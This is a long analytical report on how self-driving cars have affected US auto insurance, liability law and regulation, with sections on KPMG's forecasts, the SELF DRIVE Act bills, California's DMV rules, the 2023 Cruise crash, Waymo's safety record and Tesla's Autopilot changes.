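KPMG was right that repairs would become more expensive, but it underestimated how quickly. InsuranceNewsNet's *Driver and vehicle risk continue to contribute to higher auto claim frequency* reported that the average cost of vehicle and property damage claims had risen 47% since 2020. At KPMG's rate of 3.6% a year, that would have taken about 11 years. KPMG was only partly right about the cause. A bumper with sensors costs more to replace than a plain one, but NAIC attributes the 2022 spike in losses to general inflation. The rise slowed in 2024, when the average collision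 claim became cheaper and the average injury claim rose another 9.2%, according to Autobody News' *Auto Insurance Trends Report*.

Driver assistance has had some of the effect KPMG predicted. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, told KPMG in 2015 that cars with systems to prevent front-end crashes had 7% to 15% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. But a 15% fall in claims saves an insurer nothing if the average claim costs 18% more.

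### The executives who expected little change

Before KPMG published its forecast, it asked insurers what they expected. The survey in its *Automobile insurance in the era of autonomous vehicles* (2015) covered senior executives whose companies collected almost $85 billion a year in auto premiums, roughly a third of the national total. The survey was small, and the published percentages are all consistent with a sample of 31 people.

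Thirty-two percent of the executives expected driverless cars to have no material effect on the industry within ten years. For the second half of that period, 2021 to 2025, 58% expected little or no effect on their own business and 16% expected a large one. Three-quarters rated their companies unprepared, and 68% had set aside no money to prepare. KPMG worried that the scale of the change over the next decade "may not be fully appreciated".

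The executives were much closer to the truth about that decade. This doesn't prove that they understood the technology better. Only 29% considered themselves very knowledgeable about driverless cars, and assuming that an old industry will look much the same in ten years is usually right. Their forecasts for the period after 2025 were closer to KPMG's, with 49% expecting a large effect, and it is too early to tell whether they were right.

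The executives also disagreed with KPMG about profits. KPMG argued that insurers could not cut costs such as offices and computer systems as fast as their premiums would fall. In its example, a company that lost half its premiums would go from spending $102.90 on claims and expenses for every $100 of premium to $116.90. Most of the executives (68%) thought driverless cars would leave underwriting profits unchanged. Underwriting profit is what remains of premiums after claims and expenses, and personal auto insurers had not made one since 2008. In 2025 they made an underwriting profit of about $28.9 billion, according to figures from the ratings agency AM Best in Claims Journal's *US P/C Industry Books Best Result in a Decade* (2026), helped by the earlier price rises. This is a poor test of KPMG's argument because premiums had grown a great deal by then instead of halving.

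KPMG had something to gain from alarming insurers, since its white paper ends with an offer to help them prepare. But its advice was fairly cautious. It told companies to model the possible effects, watch for early signs, and make bigger changes only as those signs appeared. An insurer would have lost little by following this advice, but one that took the headline literally and left the business would have missed the industry's most profitable year in a long time.

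### How robotaxi fleets are insured

KPMG expected fleets of cars that people could summon by phone, and Waymo runs one. The insurance for such a fleet is commercial, so it does not appear in the personal auto figures. Losses that a robotaxi company pays out of its own funds do not count as insurance. Personal auto insurance could therefore lose business to robotaxis without commercial insurance gaining as much.

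A company with a good safety record has a reason to keep some of its risk instead of insuring all of it. Commercial auto insurance prices have risen every quarter for fifteen years, according to the NAIC, and insurers have become less willing to sell coverage because claims have grown more frequent and more expensive. A study of insurance claims found that Waymo had far fewer per mile than human drivers. If an insurer charged Waymo close to the ordinary fleet rate, Waymo would be paying for other companies' crashes. Specialised policies priced by the mile may solve this if insurers have enough data to trust the lower rate.

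Robotaxis are still too rare to have taken much business from personal auto insurers. InsuranceNewsNet counted about 265 million insured private passenger vehicles in 2023, and dividing 2025 premiums by that count gives an average of about $1,400 a vehicle. If each of Waymo's 4,000 cars had led ten households to give up a car, which is a generous assumption, insurers would have lost about $56 million a year, or 0.015% of personal auto premiums. With the 20,000 cars that Waymo wants by the end of 2027, the loss would be $280 million, still less than 0.1%. Premiums grew by almost $20 billion in 2025 alone, so a loss of either size would be very hard to find in a national insurer's accounts.

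An insurer with many customers in San Francisco or Phoenix could notice a decline sooner, because self-driving cars are concentrated in a few cities. Households there might also keep their cars but drive them less, which would reduce claims without reducing the number of policies. Progressive and Allstate, two of the largest auto insurers, have for years warned in their annual reports that driverless cars could disrupt their business.

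KPMG's 2030 scenario also had carmakers including insurance in the price of the car. Tesla has sold insurance to its customers since 2019, though separately from the car. It competes with traditional insurers, but a household that switches to Tesla's insurance still buys personal auto insurance, so the market stays the same size.

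## Did the expected laws and safety rules arrive?

KPMG's insurance forecast depended on new federal rules as well as on engineering progress. KPMG expected the federal government to require car-to-car radios, and in its scenario set in 2030, NHTSA had ordered in 2025 that every new vehicle be able to drive itself. Neither requirement exists. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute dedicated to the safety of self-driving cars, and most of the new rules had come from the states.

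### The radio mandate

Claim G was that federal rules would arrive soon, including compulsory car-to-car radio. The radio requirement is its clearest test. KPMG expected NHTSA to issue the requirement around 2018 and carmakers to fit radios in all new vehicles by about 2022. KPMG mistook an August 2014 advance notice, which only asks for comments before the agency drafts a rule, for a formal proposal. Even so, KPMG's dates were close to the agency's own. NHTSA published the formal proposal in January 2017, with a timetable that assumed a final rule in 2019 and radios in all new cars by 2023.

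The Trump administration took office eight days later and did not pursue the proposal. Carmakers also disagreed over whether to use the Wi-Fi-like radio that NHTSA had chosen or a newer one based on mobile phone technology. In November 2020 the Federal Communications Commission gave more than half of the reserved radio band to Wi-Fi and similar uses. NHTSA formally withdrew its proposal in November 2023.

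Without a mandate, the first buyers of such a radio would have gained almost nothing. If 10% of cars have one, both cars have one in only 1% of two-car encounters. At 50%, the figure is 25%. RAND's interviewees had doubted that cars needed the radios, and Waymo's robotaxis rely on their own sensors and maps.

### Congress

Congress came closest to a self-driving law in 2017. The House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act that September without a recorded vote, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later. Both would have stopped states from regulating the design and performance of self-driving cars. They would also have let manufacturers deploy many more cars that did not meet federal standards written with human drivers in mind. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer, and the House bill would have raised that limit to 100,000 in stages.

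The Senate sponsors wanted to pass their bill without a full debate, which any one senator can prevent. Several Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein and Richard Blumenthal, blocked it, arguing that state rules would disappear years before federal ones replaced them. Some senators and the plaintiffs' lawyers' lobby also wanted the bill to stop companies from forcing injured people into arbitration. Both bills preserved the right to sue under state law, but that right does little for a rider who has already agreed to arbitrate. The terms that Waymo and other companies later adopted suggest this worry was reasonable. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg while the bill was pending, and a final attempt to attach it to other legislation failed in December 2018. Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* reports that supporters tried again in 2021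 without success.

The third version, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, relies on a "safety case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The manufacturer would have to describe the car's hardware and software, the conditions it can drive in, and how it responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. The manufacturer could then sell the car without the government's approval, though NHTSA could ask to see the safety case. Carmakers already certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards.

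Sidley points out a difficulty with the bill. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so they normally contain measurable requirements. Under the bill, the test is instead whether a car can respond "appropriately" or allow "sufficient" time for a human to take over. If NHTSA found a safety case unconvincing and the manufacturer disagreed, a judge would have no number to check.

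Under the draft, states could not ban the sale of a car whose manufacturer had a safety case, and they could not demand their own reports on serious crashes. They would keep control of traffic law, vehicle registration and insurance. Senator Ted Cruz argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz* that conflicting state laws and the lack of a federal standard have slowed the adoption of self-driving cars. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft would leave companies unaccountable to state and local governments.

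The bill, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), appears to leave injury lawsuits alone. It states that complying with its requirements "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law that includes most of tort law. But the main federal car-safety law has contained a similar clause since 1966, and that clause has not always kept courts from blocking lawsuits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman argued that her 1987 car should have had a driver's air bag. The Supreme Court blocked the suit because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a state jury could not hold a company liable for its choice. In 2011 the court allowed a suit over a missing shoulder belt because letting carmakers choose whether to install one had not been an important federal aim.

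Rules that NHTSA wrote under the bill could still override state law, which is called preemption, even though the bill itself preserves lawsuits. A safety case leaves most design decisions to the manufacturer, which could argue, as Honda did, that the government intended to leave them there. This argument looks weaker than Honda's because the bill does not list approved designs to choose from. A safety case could also help an injured person by revealing a danger that the company knew about and accepted.

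| Bill | Furthest step | Effect on state safety rules | Effect on injury lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | Passed the House | Would have blocked state rules on design and performance | Preserved them |
| AV START Act, 2017 | Approved by a Senate committee | Much the same | Preserved them, but did not restrict arbitration |
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | Approved by a House subcommittee, 12–11 | Would block sales bans if the maker has a safety case | Preserves them, subject to later federal rules |
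| BUILD America 250 Act, 2026 | Approved by a House committee, 62–2 | Would apply existing federal preemption on truck safety to driverless trucks | No limit among its main provisions |

The subcommittee vote on the 2026 SELF DRIVE Act split along party lines, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it but still expected a bipartisan law eventually. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026), which announced the full committee's votes in May, did not list the bill. PolicySoup's tracker, *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still had it in committee in mid-August, and there was no sign by early December that it had moved. By then, the bill's September 30 deadline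 for a federal crash database had passed.

Driverless trucks got further because a different committee handles them. The House transportation committee included them in its $580 billion highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), a lawyers' summary, has a premature headline, since only the committee had voted. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would also require a human on board trucks carrying certain hazardous materials.

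In August the Senate voted 90–6 for a stopgap that would extend the current highway law to December 11, according to Roads & Bridges' *Senate Passes Stopgap Transportation Extension, Pushing IIJA Deadline to December*. The long-term bill was still unfinished on November 18, when Wilson (2026) reported on a campaign against it in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. If Congress does not pass these bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

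### What the federal regulator did without a new law

NHTSA began by publishing guidance in 2016, followed by a shorter version in 2017 that invited companies to publish voluntary assessments of their own safety. According to the law firm Covington & Burling's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), NHTSA doesn't approve or comment on these assessments, and companies have mostly submitted general descriptions of their products.

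NHTSA became stricter in June 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or driver assistance. The order relied on the agency's existing power to demand information, so Congress did not have to act. It gave injured people and their lawyers a public record of earlier crashes, though companies could withhold parts of their reports as confidential.

NHTSA's strongest existing power is the recall. Federal law requires manufacturers to fix defects that create an unreasonable safety risk, including defects in software. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The Key Largo plaintiffs were already suing over the weakness of those checks. NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla's more advanced system performs in poor visibility, an inquiry covering 3.2 million vehicles, according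 to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

A recall does not guarantee that the repair works. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 to stop them from driving into highway construction zones, but some of its cars drove into such zones again in November.

In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a framework for self-driving vehicles whose stated aims included "removing unnecessary regulatory barriers". In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the department also promised to cut red tape. Much of the resulting work removes requirements that make little sense without a human driver. In June 2026 the department proposed dropping the rule that highly automated cars must have brake pedals, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A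 2022 rule had already adapted the crash-protection standards to cars without steering wheels.

Rules for how the cars drive are at an earlier stage. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was working on requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road. In 2013, NHTSA called regulation of their technical performance premature. Thirteen years later, the country still had no federal standard for driving software, and claim G failed on this point as well as on the radios. Villasenor and RAND correctly expected such standards to take a long time.

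### How the states filled the gap

The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, while states license drivers, register cars, write traffic laws and set insurance requirements. This division works less well when the vehicle drives itself. A state that tests whether a robotaxi can drive safely is doing what it does for any new driver, but it is also judging a machine's performance, which is normally a federal job.

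According to KPMG, four states and Washington, D.C. had laws in early 2015 allowing companies to test automated vehicles on public roads, and eleven other states had introduced bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures later counted 29 states with legislation on self-driving vehicles. Arizona and Kansas have since passed laws, bringing the total above thirty. The count includes some narrow laws, such as those that only let trucks drive close together in a linked convoy.

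Some states require permits, some allow only testing, and others require a person behind the wheel. Washington, D.C. was among the first places to legislate, but its council delayed a vote on allowing driverless services in November 2026. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes a debate about jobs and public safety. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports opposition and lawsuits in states that are writing rules for driverless trucks. These disputes don't fit well with the view in the opinion column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) that injury lawyers are the biggest obstacle to safer cars.

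### California

California has the most detailed rules. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy driverless cars and a second approval from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. California DMV (2021) announced deployment permits that let Cruise and Waymo charge the public for their services.

The California DMV adopted much broader rules on April 28, 2026. A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each of the two test phases requires 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

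These distances are too short to prove that a car is safe. In 2012, an American driver was in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, according to NHTSA figures. A car that crashed three times as often would still have more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100,000 miles without a crash. Waymo's fleet drives about 100,000 miles in California every seven hours.

The mileage is therefore only a minimum, and the state relies more on the safety case, which must cover at least 14 topics. The DMV evaluates the safety case and can hire outside experts to help, whereas the federal bill would not require anyone to approve it. The DMV must also decide that the car does not pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. That gives officials room to deal with unfamiliar problems but makes their decisions harder to predict.

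The rules still apply once a service is running. A company must respond within 72 hours to a police notice that one of its cars broke a traffic law. Emergency officials can order a fleet to leave an area, and the company must direct its cars out within two minutes. The DMV can suspend a company's whole permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023, or restrict only its fleet size, routes, speed, or the weather it drives in.

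On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and in another incident a car appeared to try to get around a rolling roadblock run by the highway patrol. The DMV called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective work.

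Waymo has said nobody was hurt. Without an injury or damaged property, nobody had a claim worth bringing to court, but the regulator could still act. The California order also led Waymo to pause its freeway service nationwide, Aguilar Prieto reported.

The federal bill might not have prevented such an order. Sidley reads it as blocking state limits on making, selling or introducing the cars, which could leave states free to control those already on the road. California's requirements for a two-way voice link and a light showing that the car is driving itself are more vulnerable to federal law. Covington suggests that existing law might override them because both concern vehicle design. The Teamsters union in California has promised to challenge the state's rules in court.

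The DMV also licenses carmakers and dealers, which gives it influence over driver assistance. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and it threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in California. Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing there and kept the licence. Buyers who sued over Tesla's self-driving claims have not yet won anything comparable.

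### Laws about the lawsuits themselves

Some states have changed liability rules directly, though mostly in limited ways. Nevada, Florida and Michigan protect a carmaker if somebody else converts its vehicle into a self-driving one and the conversion causes an injury, which is the kind of protection Villasenor wanted. Tennessee's 2017 statute leaves liability for crashes to products liability and common law. Michigan went further in 2016 by requiring manufacturers that run self-driving ride services under its law to assume liability whenever the automated system is at fault. Google had made a similar promise the year before.

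In Florida, by contrast, Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill, filed by Republican senator Tom Leek, died in the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, seven months after the Key Largo verdict, but Leek can file it again. Electrek reported that, according to state records, a lobbying firm recently began representing Tesla on liability for driver assistance. If a similar bill passes, manufacturers could owe less in later cases even if the Key Largo award survives on appeal.

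Congress is also considering the Know Before You Drive Act, which would ban companies from describing driver assistance in ways that lead a reasonable person to think the system can drive by itself (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup*, 2026). Regulators and state attorneys general would enforce the ban, so a buyer would not have to prove which advertisement she had seen.

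### Britain's licensing law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the kind of broad statute that the United States never passed. It adds a licensing system to the earlier rule that insurers pay victims first, so the government must authorise a vehicle before anyone can legally use it as self-driving. The test is whether the vehicle will be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

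Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine that company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. A person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, though they must take over when it properly prompts them to. Services without such a person need a licensed operator. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle as self-driving without authorisation.

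Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that small commercial pilots could start earlier, in spring 2026. Britain will thus wait more than three years to use all of its comprehensive law, while American companies already carry passengers under state rules. The delay is partly because the Act left so much to later regulations, including the detailed safety principles.

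### Did existing law cope?

Claim B, that existing tort law will be adequate without broad new statutes, has held up well as Villasenor stated it. American judges have so far handled self-driving car cases with ordinary negligence, products liability and contract law. No state has replaced those rules with a new system for compensating victims of self-driving cars. Villasenor's version of the claim allowed for some narrow statutes and, in the long run, federal safety standards.

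The thirty or more state laws do not refute Villasenor, because most of them cover whether the cars may operate, who gets the traffic ticket and how much insurance a company needs. But they do help injured people use tort law. California's $5 million requirement means there is money to collect, and its definition of a manufacturer helps a victim identify whom to sue. Judges therefore had these laws to draw on as well as the precedents he relied on in 2014.

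The evidence that courts coped is thin, however, because so few cases have reached a verdict and the main one is still on appeal.

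## Did the threat of lawsuits make self-driving cars safer, or slow them down?

Companies had to decide what to build and sell long before any jury ruled, so their decisions are also evidence about the effects of liability. Villasenor expected products liability law to give manufacturers very strong incentives to make safe cars (claim C) without delaying those cars. Marchant and Lindor were the main source of claim D, that fear of liability would delay or stop the technology.

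### Why companies delayed or withdrew

Gary Marchant made the case for claim D again in 2020, this time with the computer scientist Rida Bazzi. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, they called manufacturers' worries about lawsuits "one of the greatest roadblocks" to faster deployment, but offered little direct evidence. They cited news reports that several companies were slowing their plans, but the reasons given were uncertainty about how safe the cars needed to be and how to prove it. Marchant and Bazzi inferred that worry about juries also contributed.

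That inference is plausible, but a company that cannot show its car is safe has an engineering problem as well as a legal one. Cruise, one of the companies in those reports, postponed a launch planned for 2019, and its 2023 crash suggests that the software had not been ready.

Marchant and Bazzi also point to Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who sued GM over a collision with a Cruise car. Police blamed only Nilsson in their report, but GM settled. If companies pay for crashes they did not cause, their liability can exceed the harm they do. But GM kept funding Cruise for six more years, so it could evidently afford claims like Nilsson's.

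Audi provides better evidence. In 2017 it unveiled Traffic Jam Pilot, a level 3 system for its A8 saloon that would drive in slow motorway traffic while the driver looked away. CarAdvice's *Audi to take full responsibility in event of autonomous vehicle crash* quoted an Audi manager as saying the company accepted liability when customers used the system as intended. Audi gave up the plan in 2020. Lindland (2020) reported in *Audi Traffic Jam Pilot Level 3 Driving Assistance Tech Delayed* that Audi's own lawyers had warned executives that the company would be responsible even for a system that was "99.9% safe", and that liability was part of the reason Audi turned to driver assistance.

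Audi said publicly that regulators had no process for approving a level 3 system, and that the A8 was too far through its model life to wait for one. Two months later, the United Nations body that writes these vehicle rules adopted its first level 3 standard. Mercedes-Benz then sold Drive Pilot under that standard and promised to take responsibility for crashes. Mercedes faced the same German law as Audi, so liability alone cannot have been enough to keep a carmaker out of the market.

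Mercedes later dropped Drive Pilot for other reasons, telling WardsAuto that state-by-state certification in America was complex and that customers gained too little from the system. BMW is also discontinuing its level 3 system, and its head of development said demand was too weak to make it profitable. Stellantis, the owner of Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its version in 2025 because of its cost, the work of validating it and limited consumer interest, according to S&P Global (2026). The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and worked only in narrow conditions.

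Liability may have contributed to that weak demand. S&P Global links the narrow operating limits to the manufacturer's liability whenever a level 3 system is driving. A company that pays for crashes has a reason to restrict the system to easy conditions, which makes it hard to sell. However, the UN standard originally set a limit of 60 kilometres per hour, so carmakers could not have sold a faster system even if they had been willing to pay for its crashes.

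Industry surveys also rank liability below other obstacles. In January 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 91 decision-makers, according to Movemnt. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports that they named high costs as their biggest difficulty and put uncertainty about product liability and regulation in the middle of the list. Because the survey combined liability with regulation, it is hard to tell how much liability alone concerned them. In the previous survey, from 2023, about 60% of respondents called regulation the biggest bottleneck, and an average of 32% chose technology (McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*).

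The clearest case of a legal threat stopping a product involved a regulator. In October 2016 NHTSA demanded safety information from Comma.ai, a start-up about to sell a $999 kit that would steer and brake an ordinary car. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled the kit the same week, saying he did not want to spend his life dealing with "regulators and lawyers". A few weeks later he released the software for free.

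Liability therefore seems to have had more effect on which products carmakers sold than on how fast the technology as a whole advanced. When a system needs supervision, the carmaker can still blame the driver, and it saves money on sensors and testing. In McKinsey's 2023 survey, 52% of experts expected the mass market for private cars to move to level 3 or higher. In 2025, 39% expected that by 2035, while 49% expected advanced driver assistance to dominate. Marchant and Lindor did not foresee that fear of lawsuits might lead companies to keep human drivers in charge, even though their attention would wander.

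### The Cruise crash

Cruise, Waymo and Tesla faced broadly the same American tort law but behaved very differently, and Cruise's case has the fullest public record.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light changed, a woman began to cross the road beyond the intersection against the pedestrian signal. The safety engineer Philip Koopman reconstructed the next few seconds in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using reports that Cruise had commissioned.

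1. The woman spent 2.6 seconds in the Cruise car's lane. The software predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived, so it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour.
2. Oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour, and its driver fled.
3. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead. The car could have avoided her completely by braking at once. It reacted about half a second later and ran over her.
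4. The car stopped, but its software had classified the collision as a side impact. A twentieth of a second later it started to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman read the same engineering report and disagreed, although no human driver could have reacted instantly either. The dragging is much harder to defend. A camera on the side of the car showed the woman's legs throughout, and remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds. If Cruise had programmed its cars to wait for a human's approval before moving again after hitting somebody, the woman would probably have avoided the worst of her injuries. Such a simple alternative would help a lawyer argue that the design was defective.

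By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's DMV that day by playing a 45-second video, but did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly. The state utilities commission alleged that Cruise told a commission analyst the car had stopped on impact and did not supply the video until October 19, according to Fortune (2023).

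Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA and out of another report ten days after the crash. It later admitted to a criminal charge of submitting a false record, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 people and found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. They faulted poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, and a fixation on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the original collision. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel also represented GM, and that the firm described Cruise's internal discussions at length but said nothing about GM's.

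| Consequence for Cruise | Time after the crash | Size |
|---|---|---|
| GM stops funding the robotaxi business | 14 months | $0.5 billion in charges, after an investment of more than $10 billion |
| DMV suspends its driverless permits | 22 days | No driverless passenger service again |
| Settlement with the injured woman | 3 to 7 months | $8 million to $12 million |
| NHTSA civil penalty | 12 months | $1.5 million |
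| Federal criminal fine | 13 months | $500,000 |
| Utilities commission penalty | Almost 9 months | $112,500 |

Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Pays More Than $8 Million in Robotaxi Settlement* (2024) relied on an unnamed source for the settlement, which the parties reached early that year. The commission fined Cruise the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise's government fines totaled $2.1 million, so settling the victim's claim cost the company about four to six times as much.

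Both sums were small compared with the loss of the permits. Cruise stopped driving nationwide, recalled all 950 of its cars and cut 24% of its workforce. Its chief executive left, along with at least eleven other people. California could suspend the permits in three weeks because Cruise needed them to operate, and officials did not have to prove what any one victim had lost. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" because Cruise had relied on a video instead of telling officials what happened. If Cruise had reported the dragging promptly, it might have kept its permits, or at least got them back sooner.

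In December 2024, GM said it was leaving the robotaxi business because of the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (Mathews, 2024) reported that leaving would save about $1 billion a year. The crash probably strengthened these commercial reasons. Cruise had been off the road for more than a year while Waymo gained customers, and GM executives had spent that year promising that its robotaxis would return. GM was also cutting back its plans for electric vehicles, so it might have abandoned a business losing this much money even without the crash.

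The $8 million to $12 million settlement would not have been a reason for GM to leave, since it equaled about three or four days of the spending GM expected to save.

### How safe is Waymo?

Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo made the comparison itself, though it used crash records that companies must file with NHTSA. An independent study that TechSpot reported in 2026 found a 68% reduction in crashes.

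The 82% figure depends on how human crashes are counted. People do not report every minor crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report almost every crash. Waymo therefore raises the human crash rate, using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the figure would be about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, but outsiders cannot easily check whether 32% is right for San Francisco or Phoenix.

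Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, avoided the problem by counting claims. Its December 2024 study with Waymo compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with more than 500,000 claims from human drivers over 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims, compared with 78 expected for human drivers over the same distance, and two injury claims, compared with 26. The gap was almost as large when the researchers compared Waymo only with human drivers in recent car models, which have more safety equipment.

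With only two injury claims, the data are consistent with a reduction in such claims of anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, and both claims were still open. Because a liability claim appears only when somebody blames the car, the study provides little evidence about crashes that Waymo could have avoided but did not legally cause. Claims are, however, the right measure of what Waymo owes.

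We can't tell from either comparison whether the cars kill fewer people. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison. An average can also hide a specific dangerous behavior. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. The cars hadn't hurt any children there, so no family could sue over an injury.

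On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars are much safer than the average human driver, but savings on ordinary claims can explain only a small part of the effort Waymo put into safety. If each claim cost the average Verisk reported for 2024, $25,118 for an injury and $5,844 for property damage, human drivers would cause about 4.4 cents of claims per mile and Waymo about 0.4 cents. Over 270 million miles, that difference would have saved Waymo almost $11 million.

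Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. The calculation understates its risk, because most drivers' insurance limits are far below what Alphabet could pay, and one catastrophic injury could cost as much as Cruise's settlement. A suspension would cost even more. At 357,000 California rides a week and an assumed $20 a ride, Waymo would lose over $14 million in fares during two weeks without a permit, more than it has ever saved in claims.

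Waymo also needs people to be willing to ride in its cars. It has published details of how its software works partly to persuade the public that it builds safety into the product, according to Semafor's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*. Before it expands, Waymo checks the system with 12 methods, including simulation and tests on closed courses, against limits it sets itself. Lawyers, regulators and passengers would all want these checks, so we can't tell from them which group Waymo had in mind.

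### What made Tesla change Autopilot?

Customers who buy Tesla's driver assistance need no permit to use it, so no state could stop those cars as quickly as California stopped Cruise. The dates of Tesla's changes show which pressures came first.

| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Autopilot locks out drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings | NHTSA opened an investigation in June, after Joshua Brown's death |
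| May 2021 | A camera inside the car starts to check drivers' attention | A fatal crash in Texas and wide publicity in April; the Key Largo suit began that spring |
| December 2023 | Recall of two million cars adds stronger warnings | An NHTSA investigation that began in August 2021 |
| March 2024 | "Full Self-Driving" becomes "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | California's DMV accused Tesla of false advertising in 2022; buyers sued the same year |
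| December 2025 | Musk says the software lets drivers text in some traffic | The $243 million Key Largo verdict in August |
| February 2026 | Tesla has stopped marketing "Autopilot" in California | The DMV threatened its sales licence in December |

Regulators had acted before four of the five changes that made the system stricter or its name more accurate. The link between regulators' actions and the changes is clearest in 2023 and 2026, when NHTSA and the DMV could each demand a specific correction. The camera in 2021 could have been a response to lawsuits, publicity or both.

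The texting announcement is the hardest to reconcile with claim C. Four months after a jury punished Tesla over a crash in which the driver had reached for his phone, its chief executive told customers they could sometimes text behind the wheel. Tesla may believe that better cameras and software make this safe, but if it feared another verdict, it would have had an obvious reason to wait for the appeal.

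Pressure from an agency also depends on its legal powers. In September 2017 the NTSB, which cannot order companies to act, recommended that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. More than two years later, Tesla had still not formally replied. The Key Largo plaintiffs said this kind of geofencing was one of the missing features.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2023 recall had worked, because drivers were still crashing after the update.

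### How much did the Key Largo verdict cost Tesla?

The jury awarded $242.6 million against Tesla. That is slightly less than the company's average daily revenue in 2025, when it took in $94.8 billion, but about 6% of its $3.8 billion profit that year. Tesla generally pays product liability claims from its own funds, according to its annual reports, so it cannot pass such a loss to an insurer.

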